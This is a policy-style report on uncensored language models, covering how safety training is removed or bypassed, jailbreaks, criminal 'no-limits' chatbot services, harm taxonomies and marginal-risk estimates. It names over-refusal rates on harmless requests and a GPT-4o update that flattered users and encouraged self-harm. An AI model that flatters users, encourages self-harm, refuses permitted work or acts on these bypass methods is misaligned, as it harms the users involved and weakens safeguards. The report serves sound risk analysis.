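# Misuse risks of uncensored language models: misinformation, unethical content and deepfake-enabling outputs

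## What an uncensored language model is

An uncensored language model is a text-producing AI model that someone has shared after deliberately removing or leaving out the tendency to refuse harmful requests. It will normally write a phishing email designed to trick people into giving up a password, a request that an ordinary chatbot will normally decline. Thousands of these models are available on public websites, many of them small enough to run on a home computer, and people use them for role-play, storytelling, security testing and crime. Critics worry mainly about misinformation, abusive or criminal content, and help with deepfakes, which are synthetic pictures, recordings or videos of real people doing or saying things they never did or said.

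### From weights to refusals

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. What it has learned is stored in its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers, usually billions of them, until the predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

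Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed it billions of examples of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. They show the model good answers to imitate, or have people rate its answers and reward the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

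A model produces refusals with the same weights it uses for all other text. Safety training makes words like "I can't help with that" the likely continuation of certain kinds of request, and the model has no separate mechanism for refusing. Commercial products often add safeguards around the model, so Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, but the filter is separate from the weights and isn't included when they are copied.

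*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a known weakness of refusal training. The training teaches a model to react to the intent apparent in a request, so users who hide their intent often get an answer. The paper's alternative is to train the model on the safety of its answer. The model answers harmless requests fully and refuses flatly unsafe ones, suggesting something safer where possible. For requests in between, it helps as far as the safety policy allows. A model trained this way can withhold the dangerous part of an answer without refusing, which makes it harder to measure safety by counting refusals.

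### The definition

An uncensored language model is one distributed, as a file or as a service, with its refusals deliberately removed or left out. Further training and direct editing of the weights can both weaken refusals.

This definition depends on what someone did to the model and what they intended, while others are based on what the model lacks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, defines them as models that lack proper content filtering or ethical safeguards and can therefore generate harmful content. Security companies use similar language. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes "unaligned models that operate without the constraints of guardrails", and Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* (2026) uses "uncensored" to mean that a service sold underground lacks the usual guardrails. *Uncensored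 AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) has a stricter definition, which requires a permanent change to the weights that removes safety constraints.

Behaviour alone does not clearly separate uncensored models from others. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested more than fifty models with unsafe instructions, and eight models, including ordinary releases from established companies, fulfilled over half of them. If those models count as uncensored, the category cannot be used to determine what removing safeguards adds.

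The word "uncensored" implies that safety training is a form of censorship. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed the developer of a removal tool, who calls safety training "censorship". Many people who use the word "uncensored" do not share that view, and this report uses it only as a name.

### What people mistake for it

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most models labeled "open source" are only open-weight, since the release leaves out the training data and the training process. Most uncensored models start as open-weight models, but the original usually has safety training and usually refuses harmful requests. Refusal rates vary widely. The 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) refused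 between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and this rate had almost no correlation with how often a model complied with harmful ones. One unmodified model in Sokhansanj's tests complied with 39% of unsafe requests, which reflects poor safety training but does not make the model uncensored.

A base model is harder to classify, because it has had no safety training to remove. It can still refuse requests, since its training text contains refusals that it can imitate, but it doesn't do so consistently. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that changing only punctuation and spacing raised one base model's rate of harmful answers to unsafe requests from 0.2% to 42.4%. Developers can also build safety into a base model during pre-training. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base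 model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% against base models whose pre-training data included regular safety reflections.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, without changing the model's weights. It works only for that conversation, so the model will still refuse the next user who makes the same request plainly. Sokhansanj adds that a good jailbreak takes skill to write and that the provider may soon block it, while an uncensored model answers direct questions and will keep doing so.

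Some commercial chatbots have looser rules than others, and providers change the rules. In the SORRY-Bench tests, most earlier versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected most requests for advice on adult content, while GPT-4o mostly answered them. OpenAI made that decision about one topic and could reverse it. GPT-4o still refused other kinds of requests.

Criminals also sell one another subscriptions to AI services advertised as having no limits, but these services could run on almost any model. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), reported that researchers examined the leaked code of one service and found an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to play the part of an AI without restrictions. It drew its answers from public articles on cybersecurity, and the advertised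 virus generator did not exist. About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Another service resold jailbroken access to Grok, a commercial chatbot, according to Todd (2026), in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Lin and colleagues cite reports that an early base model powered two more. None of these services needed an uncensored model in the strict sense, so a news story about "uncensored AI" on a criminal forum is weak evidence about uncensored models unless someone has checked which model the service runs on.

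### Hard cases

The most downloaded "uncensored" model in the study by Lin and colleagues, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model from Mistral. They count it because it has no moderation mechanisms, which may be all that matters to a criminal. It does not count under the definition above, even if Mistral left out safety training on purpose. A base model is an unfinished product that other developers train further, with or without safety training, and its maker does not normally promote it as never refusing. The distinction is narrow, because a base model would count if its publisher advertised that it would answer anything.

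Because of this choice, the study's download total partly reflects the popularity of base models, which developers routinely build on, as well as demand for uncensored models. Five of the ten most downloaded models on that list are plain base models, and going by the average the study gives, those five account for more than a quarter of all the downloads it counts.

Many models labelled "uncensored" still refuse some requests. In the sample that Lin and colleagues tested, the uncensored models answered 69% of harmful prompts without a refusal, compared with 23% for the safety-trained ones. Stokel-Walker reports that the maker of one recent model told users the model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The 69% may be too low, because the researchers counted any answer containing a stock phrase of refusal as a refusal, and a model can open with a warning and then answer in full. The Combating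 Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) calls this "hedged compliance" and puts it at 15% of responses in a pilot test of 27 models. A model is still uncensored if its maker tried to remove its refusals and only partly succeeded.

For the purpose of judging misuse, a model is uncensored if it has lost the refusals that guard against serious harm, even if it still refuses to discuss some political topics. A model that will explain how to defraud a pensioner but won't discuss Taiwan therefore counts as uncensored. A Chinese model retrained to talk freely about Taiwan does not count if it still refuses to help with poisons, though many people would call it uncensored. There is some sign that a model's country of origin affects which refusals remain after modification. In Sokhansanj's tests, modified versions of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 80% of the prompts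 built around European rules and 74% of those built around Chinese rules, while modified Western models complied more often with the prompts built around Chinese rules. With only fifty prompts and twenty modified models, a gap of six points is weak evidence.

A model can also lose some of its refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can erode a model's safety training. A clinic that adapts an open model to its own paperwork might end up with one that refuses less than the original. It would not be an uncensored model, because no one removed its refusals on purpose, but it would still be easier to misuse.

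An uncensored model can be offered as a service as well as downloaded, though in 2025 it was nearly always a file on the user's own machine. Sokhansanj examined 529 models on a large online service that autumn and found one that was uncensored. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a company that was selling access to models with their refusals removed by September 2026. Its customers don't download the models. Whether users hold the weights largely determines who can still intervene when something goes wrong.

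### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A hosted model runs on its operator's computers. Users send requests and get answers, but they never receive the model's weights. The operator can see what people ask for, close accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, and withdraw the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy, which the user controls.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could not withdraw that model in the same way, because existing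 copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file. Casper and colleagues consider it valuable for developers to publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. A developer can also issue a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Websites that host models can still delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers, though not for a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere. It is unclear how willing hosts are to do this. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests was not necessarily designed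 for that. In October 2026 the site took down one model whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar advertising still up a month later.

The contrast is less clear for the largest open-weight models, which need far more computing power than a private person owns. Tse and colleagues therefore expect their misuse to be concentrated among people with money and expertise. The Combating Terrorism Center agrees that this is an obstacle but calls it a logistical one, which disappears once somebody with enough hardware offers an uncensored model to anyone with an account. That operator could monitor, patch and withdraw the model, like any other host, but may not want to prevent harm. A business that sells access to a model because it doesn't refuse requests has an obvious reason not to look too closely at how customers use it.

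### Three groups of harm

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. When people spread it to deceive, it is called disinformation. Unethical content includes hateful and sexual material, encouragement of self-harm, and help with fraud, hacking or violence. Deepfake-enabling output is a script, program or advice that helps someone make or use a deepfake. A language model writes this text or code, while the fake face or voice normally comes from another kind of model.

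"Unethical" is the least settled of the three labels. In the SORRY-Bench tests, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models refused nearly all of the ten requests for advice on adult content, on the grounds that discussing such personal topics was unethical. GPT-4o mostly answered the same requests. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a model's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. This ambiguity also affects the tests. SORRY-Bench includes legal advice among its 44 categories of unsafe request, though most models give it freely. The list that Lin and colleagues used puts tailored financial advice and political campaigning beside child abuse and malware. A single compliance rate for "harmful" requests averages over all of these.

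## How the harms of language models are classified

Misinformation, unethical content and help with deepfakes are rough categories, and researchers have proposed many finer ones. Their classifications differ mostly because they were made for different purposes. Some classify harms by cause, others by who commits them and why, by the methods used, or by whether a chatbot's answer breaks a rule. These differences matter for uncensored models because removing a model's refusals can only affect harms that a refusal would have prevented.

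### Error and malice

Much of the vocabulary goes back to a list that researchers at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, finished in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe 21 risks in six areas:

- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity: the model reproduces the prejudice and abuse in its training text.
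- Information hazards: it reveals something true but damaging, such as a private address.
- Misinformation harms: it gives a high probability to a statement that is false.
- Malicious uses: a person sets out to do harm with it.
- Human-computer interaction harms: users trust it too much, or treat it as a person.
- Automation, access and environmental harms: its wide use costs jobs or energy, or benefits some groups more than others.

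Risks are grouped by the mechanism that causes them. Misinformation harms arise because language models predict likely sentences, and a likely sentence can be false. Removing false statements from the training text wouldn't fully solve this. A model that has read only the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a high probability to "Leila owns a cat". These harms can occur without anyone intending to deceive. In one of the paper's invented examples, a user describes the symptoms of an aneurysm and the model replies that they are probably just hungover.

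Malicious uses involve a person who intends harm, so the same false sentence can belong in either area, depending on whether somebody wanted a falsehood. The paper lists four such uses: disinformation, fraud and impersonation scams, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance or censorship. For uncensored models, intent is the most useful distinction in the scheme. The user with the aneurysm asked a reasonable question, and a model with all its refusals intact could give the same wrong answer. But a safety-trained model might refuse to write a fake news story about the vice president.

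One type of harm involves both misinformation and unethical content. Weidinger and colleagues classify "leading users to perform unethical or illegal actions" as a misinformation harm. In their example, a user asks what to do about constant fights with his wife, and the model cites made-up research in favour of "physical escalation". This is an error, because the user meant no harm and the research is false, but encouraging domestic violence is also the kind of output that safety training is supposed to prevent.

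The paper also marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". In 2021, all three misinformation risks were observed and all four malicious uses were only anticipated. There was little evidence for malicious use. One example dated from 2017, two years before GPT-2, when automated submissions swamped a US government consultation on net neutrality.

### Turning the list into a test

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides 939 questions for testing how a model handles these risks. It uses five of the six areas in the DeepMind scheme, leaving out the one on automation, access and environmental harms, and divides those five into twelve types of harm and about sixty specific risks. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers edited or removed the ones that turned out to be harmless.

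Wang and colleagues chose only questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. A response counts as safe if the model declines, disputes the premise, or gives general advice with suitable disclaimers. This makes grading easier, but they accept that it may skew the choice of questions.

I think the rule suits malicious use well and misinformation badly.

An honest error usually starts with an ordinary question that a good model should answer, and the rule excludes such questions. The 155 questions under "misinformation harms" instead ask for medical, legal or financial advice, or deal with dangerous activities, controversial subjects and false news. They test a model's caution rather than its accuracy. Wang and colleagues also moved advice to act unethically from misinformation to malicious uses, where it better fits a test of refusals.

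Answers collected from six models show the difference between the two areas. Asked for help with something illegal, GPT-4 replied in 12 words on average and Anthropic's Claude in 16, about the length of a flat refusal. On medical, legal and financial questions, GPT-4 averaged 108 words and Claude 288. Length is only a crude sign of whether a model complied, though, since Meta's LLaMA-2 wrote the longest answers of the six and was also the best at not following risky instructions. All six models are from 2023.

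The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. Only 40 of the 939 questions concern disinformation campaigns, compared with 132 on illegal activities, so a model could comply with every disinformation request and still score well.

### Who causes the harm, and why

By 2024 there were dozens of such lists, and a team led from MIT began collecting them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, up from over 700 in an early description, MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. This growth doesn't measure how much more dangerous AI has become. Each entry is a category or subcategory from one framework, and the frameworks overlap, so the same danger can appear many times under different names.

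The team sorted the entries in two ways. The first, the causal taxonomy, records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The entries divide fairly evenly on the first two questions. Of all entries, 42% attribute the harm to the AI system and 38% to a human decision, while 35% describe intentional causes and 35% unintentional ones. These figures reflect the concerns of framework writers, not how often the harms occur.

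Uncensored models are hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a company trains a model, a hobbyist removes its refusals so that it will write darker fiction, and a stranger downloads the altered version and uses it for fraud. The stranger intends the fraud and the company doesn't, but it is debatable whether fraud is an "expected outcome" of what the hobbyist did. The timing is also unclear, because the hobbyist changed the model after its original release but before releasing the altered version. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their categories simplify cases like these, where a harm results from several decisions or people keep changing a model after its release.

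Their second sorting, the domain taxonomy, goes by the kind of harm. Its seven domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These domains split into 24 subdomains, and the average framework covers eight of them. The classification keeps DeepMind's distinction between error and malice. It puts false information that a system generates "inadvertently" under misinformation, and disinformation campaigns under malicious actors and misuse, along with cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, and humiliating or sexual imagery. The domains can overlap. For instance, exposure to toxic content includes advice that encourages illegal acts as well as hate speech.

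### How people misuse AI in reported cases

All of these lists describe what could go wrong, whereas *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from cases reported in the media. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 reports from January 2023 to March 2024, covering image, audio and video generators as well as language models. They define misuse as deliberate, which excludes cases where a chatbot invents a fact or gives a biased answer and no one can be seen to have caused it.

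One study sorted cases of AI misuse by tactic. In nearly nine in ten, someone used an AI tool's existing capabilities to impersonate a real person, run fake accounts ("sockpuppeting"), fabricate evidence, make sexual images of people without their consent, or produce content in bulk. The rest were attacks on AI systems, mostly by researchers looking for weaknesses. The most common goal was to influence public opinion, at 27%, followed by making money at 21% and fraud at 18%. Harassment accounted for about 6%.

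Language models play a smaller part in these cases than the term "generative AI" might suggest. Marchal and colleagues linked tactics to media 258 times, and 78 of those links were to text. Only 3 of the 56 links for impersonation were to text, compared with 28 to audio and 21 to video. Text was the most common medium for mass production of content, with 24 of the 44 links.

An uncensored model can fall under two categories in this scheme. Altering a model so that it does what its developers didn't intend is "model diversion", one of the attacks on AI systems, and the examples include a chatbot promoted as uncensored. But a criminal chatbot service that can write phishing emails appears under "targeting and personalisation", as a way of using AI. These categories can't be used to total the harm from uncensored models, because they count the alteration and the use separately.

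The percentages also depend on what the media report. Marchal and colleagues warn that journalists favour sensational cases and that covert misuse may never come to light. The percentages therefore probably underrepresent routine misuse, such as scam emails, compared with newsworthy cases, such as a faked recording of a party leader.

### An industry list

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, publishes a safety test for chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sorts the test's twelve hazards into three groups. Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm. Nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which may be acceptable in one product but not in another. For example, a website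 that offers erotic fiction could leave sexual content out of its test.

The official test uses 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and a group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks a written rule. Answers are therefore classified by their content, with little regard to the cause of the harm. Some of the rules are permissive. A chatbot may repeat common knowledge, much as a search engine would, but it may not assemble scattered public information into a plan for a crime. A character in a story may encourage a bank robbery, but the chatbot may not do so in its own voice.

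The MLCommons test has no separate category for misinformation. The closest is specialised advice, which covers health, law, money and elections. Ghosh and colleagues tell the judges to check this advice for a disclaimer and to ignore whether it is true. The test also leaves out bias because, as MLCommons explains, bias shows up over longer contexts or repeated interactions, and the test covers only one prompt and one answer at a time.

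### Five outputs in five schemes

Suppose a language model produces the following:

- a false health claim, when a worried user asks about chest pain and the model wrongly tells them it is nothing
- a fabricated news article about a burst dam, for someone who wants to pass it off as real
- a racist joke, because a user asked for one
- a phishing email in the name of a bank
- a script for a caller who has cloned a young man's voice and wants money from his grandmother

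The table applies each paper's definitions to these outputs.

| Output | Weidinger and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False health claim | Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms | Misinformation (AI, unintentional) | Outside the scope | Specialised advice, if it has no disclaimer |
| Fabricated news article | Malicious uses | Malicious uses, or misinformation harms | Malicious actors and misuse (human, intentional) | Falsification | No category, unless it defames a living person |
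| Racist joke | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination and toxicity | No tactic of its own | Hate |
| Phishing email | Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse (human, intentional) | Counterfeit, impersonation or targeting | Nonviolent crimes |
| Script for a cloned voice | Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse (human, intentional) | Impersonation | Nonviolent crimes, if the fraud is apparent |

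The schemes agree most on the phishing email. All of them treat it as deliberate wrongdoing, and the only difference is that Marchal and colleagues ask for more detail about the sender's method.

The lists differ most in how they classify the fabricated article. In three of them, it clearly fits under deliberate misuse or falsification. Wang and colleagues include "false news" under misinformation but also have a category for disinformation campaigns, so the article could go in either. It breaks no rule on the MLCommons list, because a false report of a burst dam doesn't damage anyone's reputation. A chatbot could produce many such reports without lowering its grade on the MLCommons test, so a good grade is not evidence about misinformation.

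Under the MLCommons rules, the false health claim passes if the model adds that the user should see a doctor, and a correct answer fails without that warning. This makes some sense, because the warning may get the user to hospital, but it means the test can't identify unintentional errors. The claim's classification also depends on intent. If a seller of fake heart pills had asked for it, Weidinger and colleagues would class it as a malicious use, and it would fall within the scope of Marchal and colleagues' work.

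The racist joke clearly fits into every list that sorts harms by content, but it matches none of the tactics because nobody has done anything with it yet. If the user posted it from five hundred fake accounts, it would count as sockpuppeting and amplification.

The script for the cloned voice is the hardest to judge from the text alone. "Gran, it's me, I've lost my phone" would be harmless in a play. MLCommons tells its human judges to lean towards a benign reading when a case is truly ambiguous, so the script would probably pass unless the user had mentioned the scam. DeepMind's 2021 list leaves out risks that depend on combining language with other media, so it covers the script but not the cloned voice. Nearly all the impersonation cases that Marchal and colleagues collected involve audio or video, and a script written with a language model could easily go unrecorded.

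### What removing refusals can change

Refusals matter most for malicious uses and requests for toxic content, such as a racist joke, because the user needs the model to comply. They matter less for abuse that nobody asked for. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which language models produced toxic text in response to innocuous prompts, and a model can do this even if it still refuses harmful requests.

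Honest error hardly depends on refusals, as in the aneurysm example. Removing a model's refusals could still make things somewhat worse if the change also removes the warnings that make people check an answer, or damages what the model knows.

Bias in decisions has even less to do with whether a model is uncensored. When a recruiter asks a model to rank job applications, the model has no reason to refuse. If it learned from its training text to rank women lower, it will do so whether or not its refusals have been removed.

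Refusals address only part of two DeepMind areas, information hazards and interaction harms. A refusal can stop a model from giving out a home address or describing the most reliable way to kill oneself. Weidinger and colleagues class the suicide question as an information hazard because the dangerous answer would be true. Among interaction harms, a refusal can matter when a user is in a mental health crisis, but it does little about people trusting chatbots too much. Refusals are irrelevant to lost jobs and energy use.

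### From categories to rates

Including a harm in one of these lists does not show that it is common. Ghosh and colleagues define a hazard as a possible source of harm, and a risk as a combination of how likely something is and how bad it would be. They say that their list was not made for assessing the risk of actual harm. Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture likelihood or severity. The DeepMind labels of "observed" and "anticipated" come closer to indicating likelihood, but they date from 2021, and some are now outdated, given the cases of AI-assisted disinformation and fraud that Marchal and colleagues collected.

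Incident collections come closest to counting these harms. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that sorts 1,600 reports of real events by cause, type of harm and severity. The reports come from the public AI Incident Database, whose own page uses MIT's domains and lists 283 incidents of malicious use, 219 of discrimination and toxicity, and 109 of misinformation. The page lists an AI system as the main cause of 699 incidents and a human as the main cause of 281, so deliberate misuse appears to be the smaller share of reported incidents. That share may be growing, since MIT's *Incident timeline* shows fraud, scams and targeted manipulation making up a larger proportion of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025.

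These numbers can't be converted into rates, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident or how many harms went unreported. They also provide little information about language models in particular, since systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reported incidents. The categories don't separate models that refuse harmful requests from models that no longer do, so the counts can't show that an uncensored model caused any of these harms, or how much it added to what its user could have done by other means.

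## The argument that uncensored models add risk, and the case for having them

Critics of uncensored models usually start from what the models will write. That alone doesn't show that they make anyone less safe, because a fraudster who uses one might have managed just as well without it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Removing a model's refusals makes it produce harmful output that it would otherwise have withheld.
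2. The output is good enough to use.
3. The user could not have got the same help as easily elsewhere.
4. Existing defences, such as spam filters and the police, do not absorb the difference.
5. The added harm outweighs the benefits of having such models.

The argument can succeed for one kind of harm and fail for another, so it has to be made separately for each.

### From an answer to a usable answer

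Removing a model's refusals can make its output more harmful only if the model refused in the first place. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 requests for dangerous biology that any responsible model should decline, putting each request to each model five times. Three unmodified models, from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, each refused once in 75 attempts, so nobody needs to uncensor them to get help with such requests.

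Other models do refuse, though. NVIDIA's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Super declined 67 of the 75. Lin and colleagues' uncensored models also answered about three times as many harmful prompts as the safety-trained ones did. The premise generally holds, but the size of the effect depends on the original model, and comparing an uncensored model with a hypothetical one that always refuses overstates it.

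An uncensored model can also give a complete, confident answer that is wrong. The people who most need its help are the least able to spot its mistakes, and a test that measures compliance will count useless instructions as a harmful answer. This objection is weaker for easy tasks, since a racist message or a fake bank notice only has to be fluent. It may also weaken for difficult tasks as uncensored models improve. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months. If that gap holds, an uncensored model will be able to do next year roughly what the best commercial model can do now.

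### Compared with what?

Most of the dispute is about what users could have done without an uncensored model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open-weight models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. The same definition can be applied to uncensored models.

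Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of that paper, describes a study that left this comparison out. In October 2023 a group at MIT reported on what a malicious user could learn from open models about making pandemic-causing pathogens, and advised against letting model weights spread. The group hadn't checked what the same user could find on the internet. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI then ran that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. These results are now out of date as evidence about biology. Weidener and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 has since outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own specialities. But the MIT study needed a comparison group regardless of what the result would have been.

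For most text, the obvious alternative to an uncensored model is an ordinary chatbot. A fraudster can ask for the text without mentioning the fraud, and if the chatbot still refuses, a jailbreak may work. According to the *International AI Safety Report* update, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. An uncensored model may save such attackers a few hours at most.

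Most people are less skilled and less patient. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how users react to refusals without running an experiment on them. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did after refusals and after answers in conversation logs from 15 models. In 7 of the 13 cases he could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other 6 it had no clear effect. Refusals therefore turn some people away, but the logs can't show whether those people were dangerous, or whether they went straight to another website.

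Jailbreaking a hosted chatbot can also cost users their accounts, a risk that somebody running an uncensored model at home doesn't face.

### Six steps for assessing a misuse risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling, a method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
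2. Describe the existing risk, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The four on targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. Those are also the four kinds of misuse that would rely mainly on a language model. The other three studies concerned cloned voices, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increased the risk.

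They also assessed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years, nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models made it much easier for a non-expert to produce them of a particular person. There were already victims, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could realistically withdraw them.

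The conclusion about security flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have improved greatly since February 2024, so that assumption needs checking again. Stanford HAI's summary warns against treating low marginal risk today as proof that the risk will stay low.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

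### A formula and two invented cases

Marginal risk can be written as a subtraction:

*added harm = harm per success × (attempts × success rate with the uncensored model − attempts × success rate with the best alternative)*

The number of attempts can differ between the two halves of the formula, because an easier method may attract more people. An attempt counts as a success only if it gets past any existing defences. The formula assumes that each success does the same damage in both halves. If an uncensored model also makes each crime worse, each half needs its own figure for harm.

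*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert opinion, and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for phishing, ransomware and other attacks. However, comparing uncensored models with a baseline of no AI overstates the risk they add, because a user who can't get one will usually turn to another AI.

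All the numbers in the next two cases are invented.

In the first case, text is easy to produce without an uncensored model. Suppose a gang sends a million fake bank notices a month, and each victim loses $500. An ordinary chatbot will write a polite bank notice for anyone who doesn't mention fraud, and with its help the gang finds 100 victims a month. An uncensored model makes the notices slightly more convincing, which raises the number to 105. The gang still sends only a million because it doesn't have enough email accounts to send more. The added harm is $500 × (105 − 100), or $2,500 a month. Counting all the fraud committed with the uncensored model would give $52,500, including $50,000 that victims would have lost anyway.

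In the second, help is scarce. Forty people who can't program want to break into a small company's network and demand a ransom. With only online forums to learn from, ten of them try, each with a 2% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.2. With an uncensored model, all forty try, each with a 10% chance, and the expected number is 4. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected added harm is $200,000 × (4 − 0.2), or $760,000.

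Most of the added harm comes from the extra people who try. If only the original ten had tried, the added harm would have been $160,000. An experiment that gives volunteers a task and compares their scores measures the success rate, but not the increase in how many people try.

The result also depends heavily on what people would use instead. If 35 of the forty would have used a jailbroken commercial chatbot, each with an 8% chance of success, the expected number of successes without the uncensored model is 2.8, and the added harm falls to $240,000.

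The first case can also be the larger one. Ten thousand such gangs would add $25 million a month, more than thirty times the figure for the ransoms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### When the baseline moves

If each new uncensored model is compared only with last year's, every release adds just a little risk while the total keeps growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up. Companies have some reason to favor a moving baseline. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to justify releasing a model partly by how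 little risk it adds relative to competitors' models.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this reasoning as a slippery slope for open-weight models in particular, because their release is irreversible.

Deleting a single uncensored model from a website may achieve almost nothing, because thousands of others are available. But judging whether the world would be safer without any uncensored models requires a comparison with a world in which none exist, and the difference in risk can be much larger. People on opposite sides of this debate are sometimes both right because they are using different baselines.

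### Defences outside the model

Most misuse has to pass through a service that someone else controls, such as an email provider, a bank or a social media platform. Kapoor and colleagues point out that filters can catch phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. Any extra emails produced with an uncensored model do no harm if the filters stop them.

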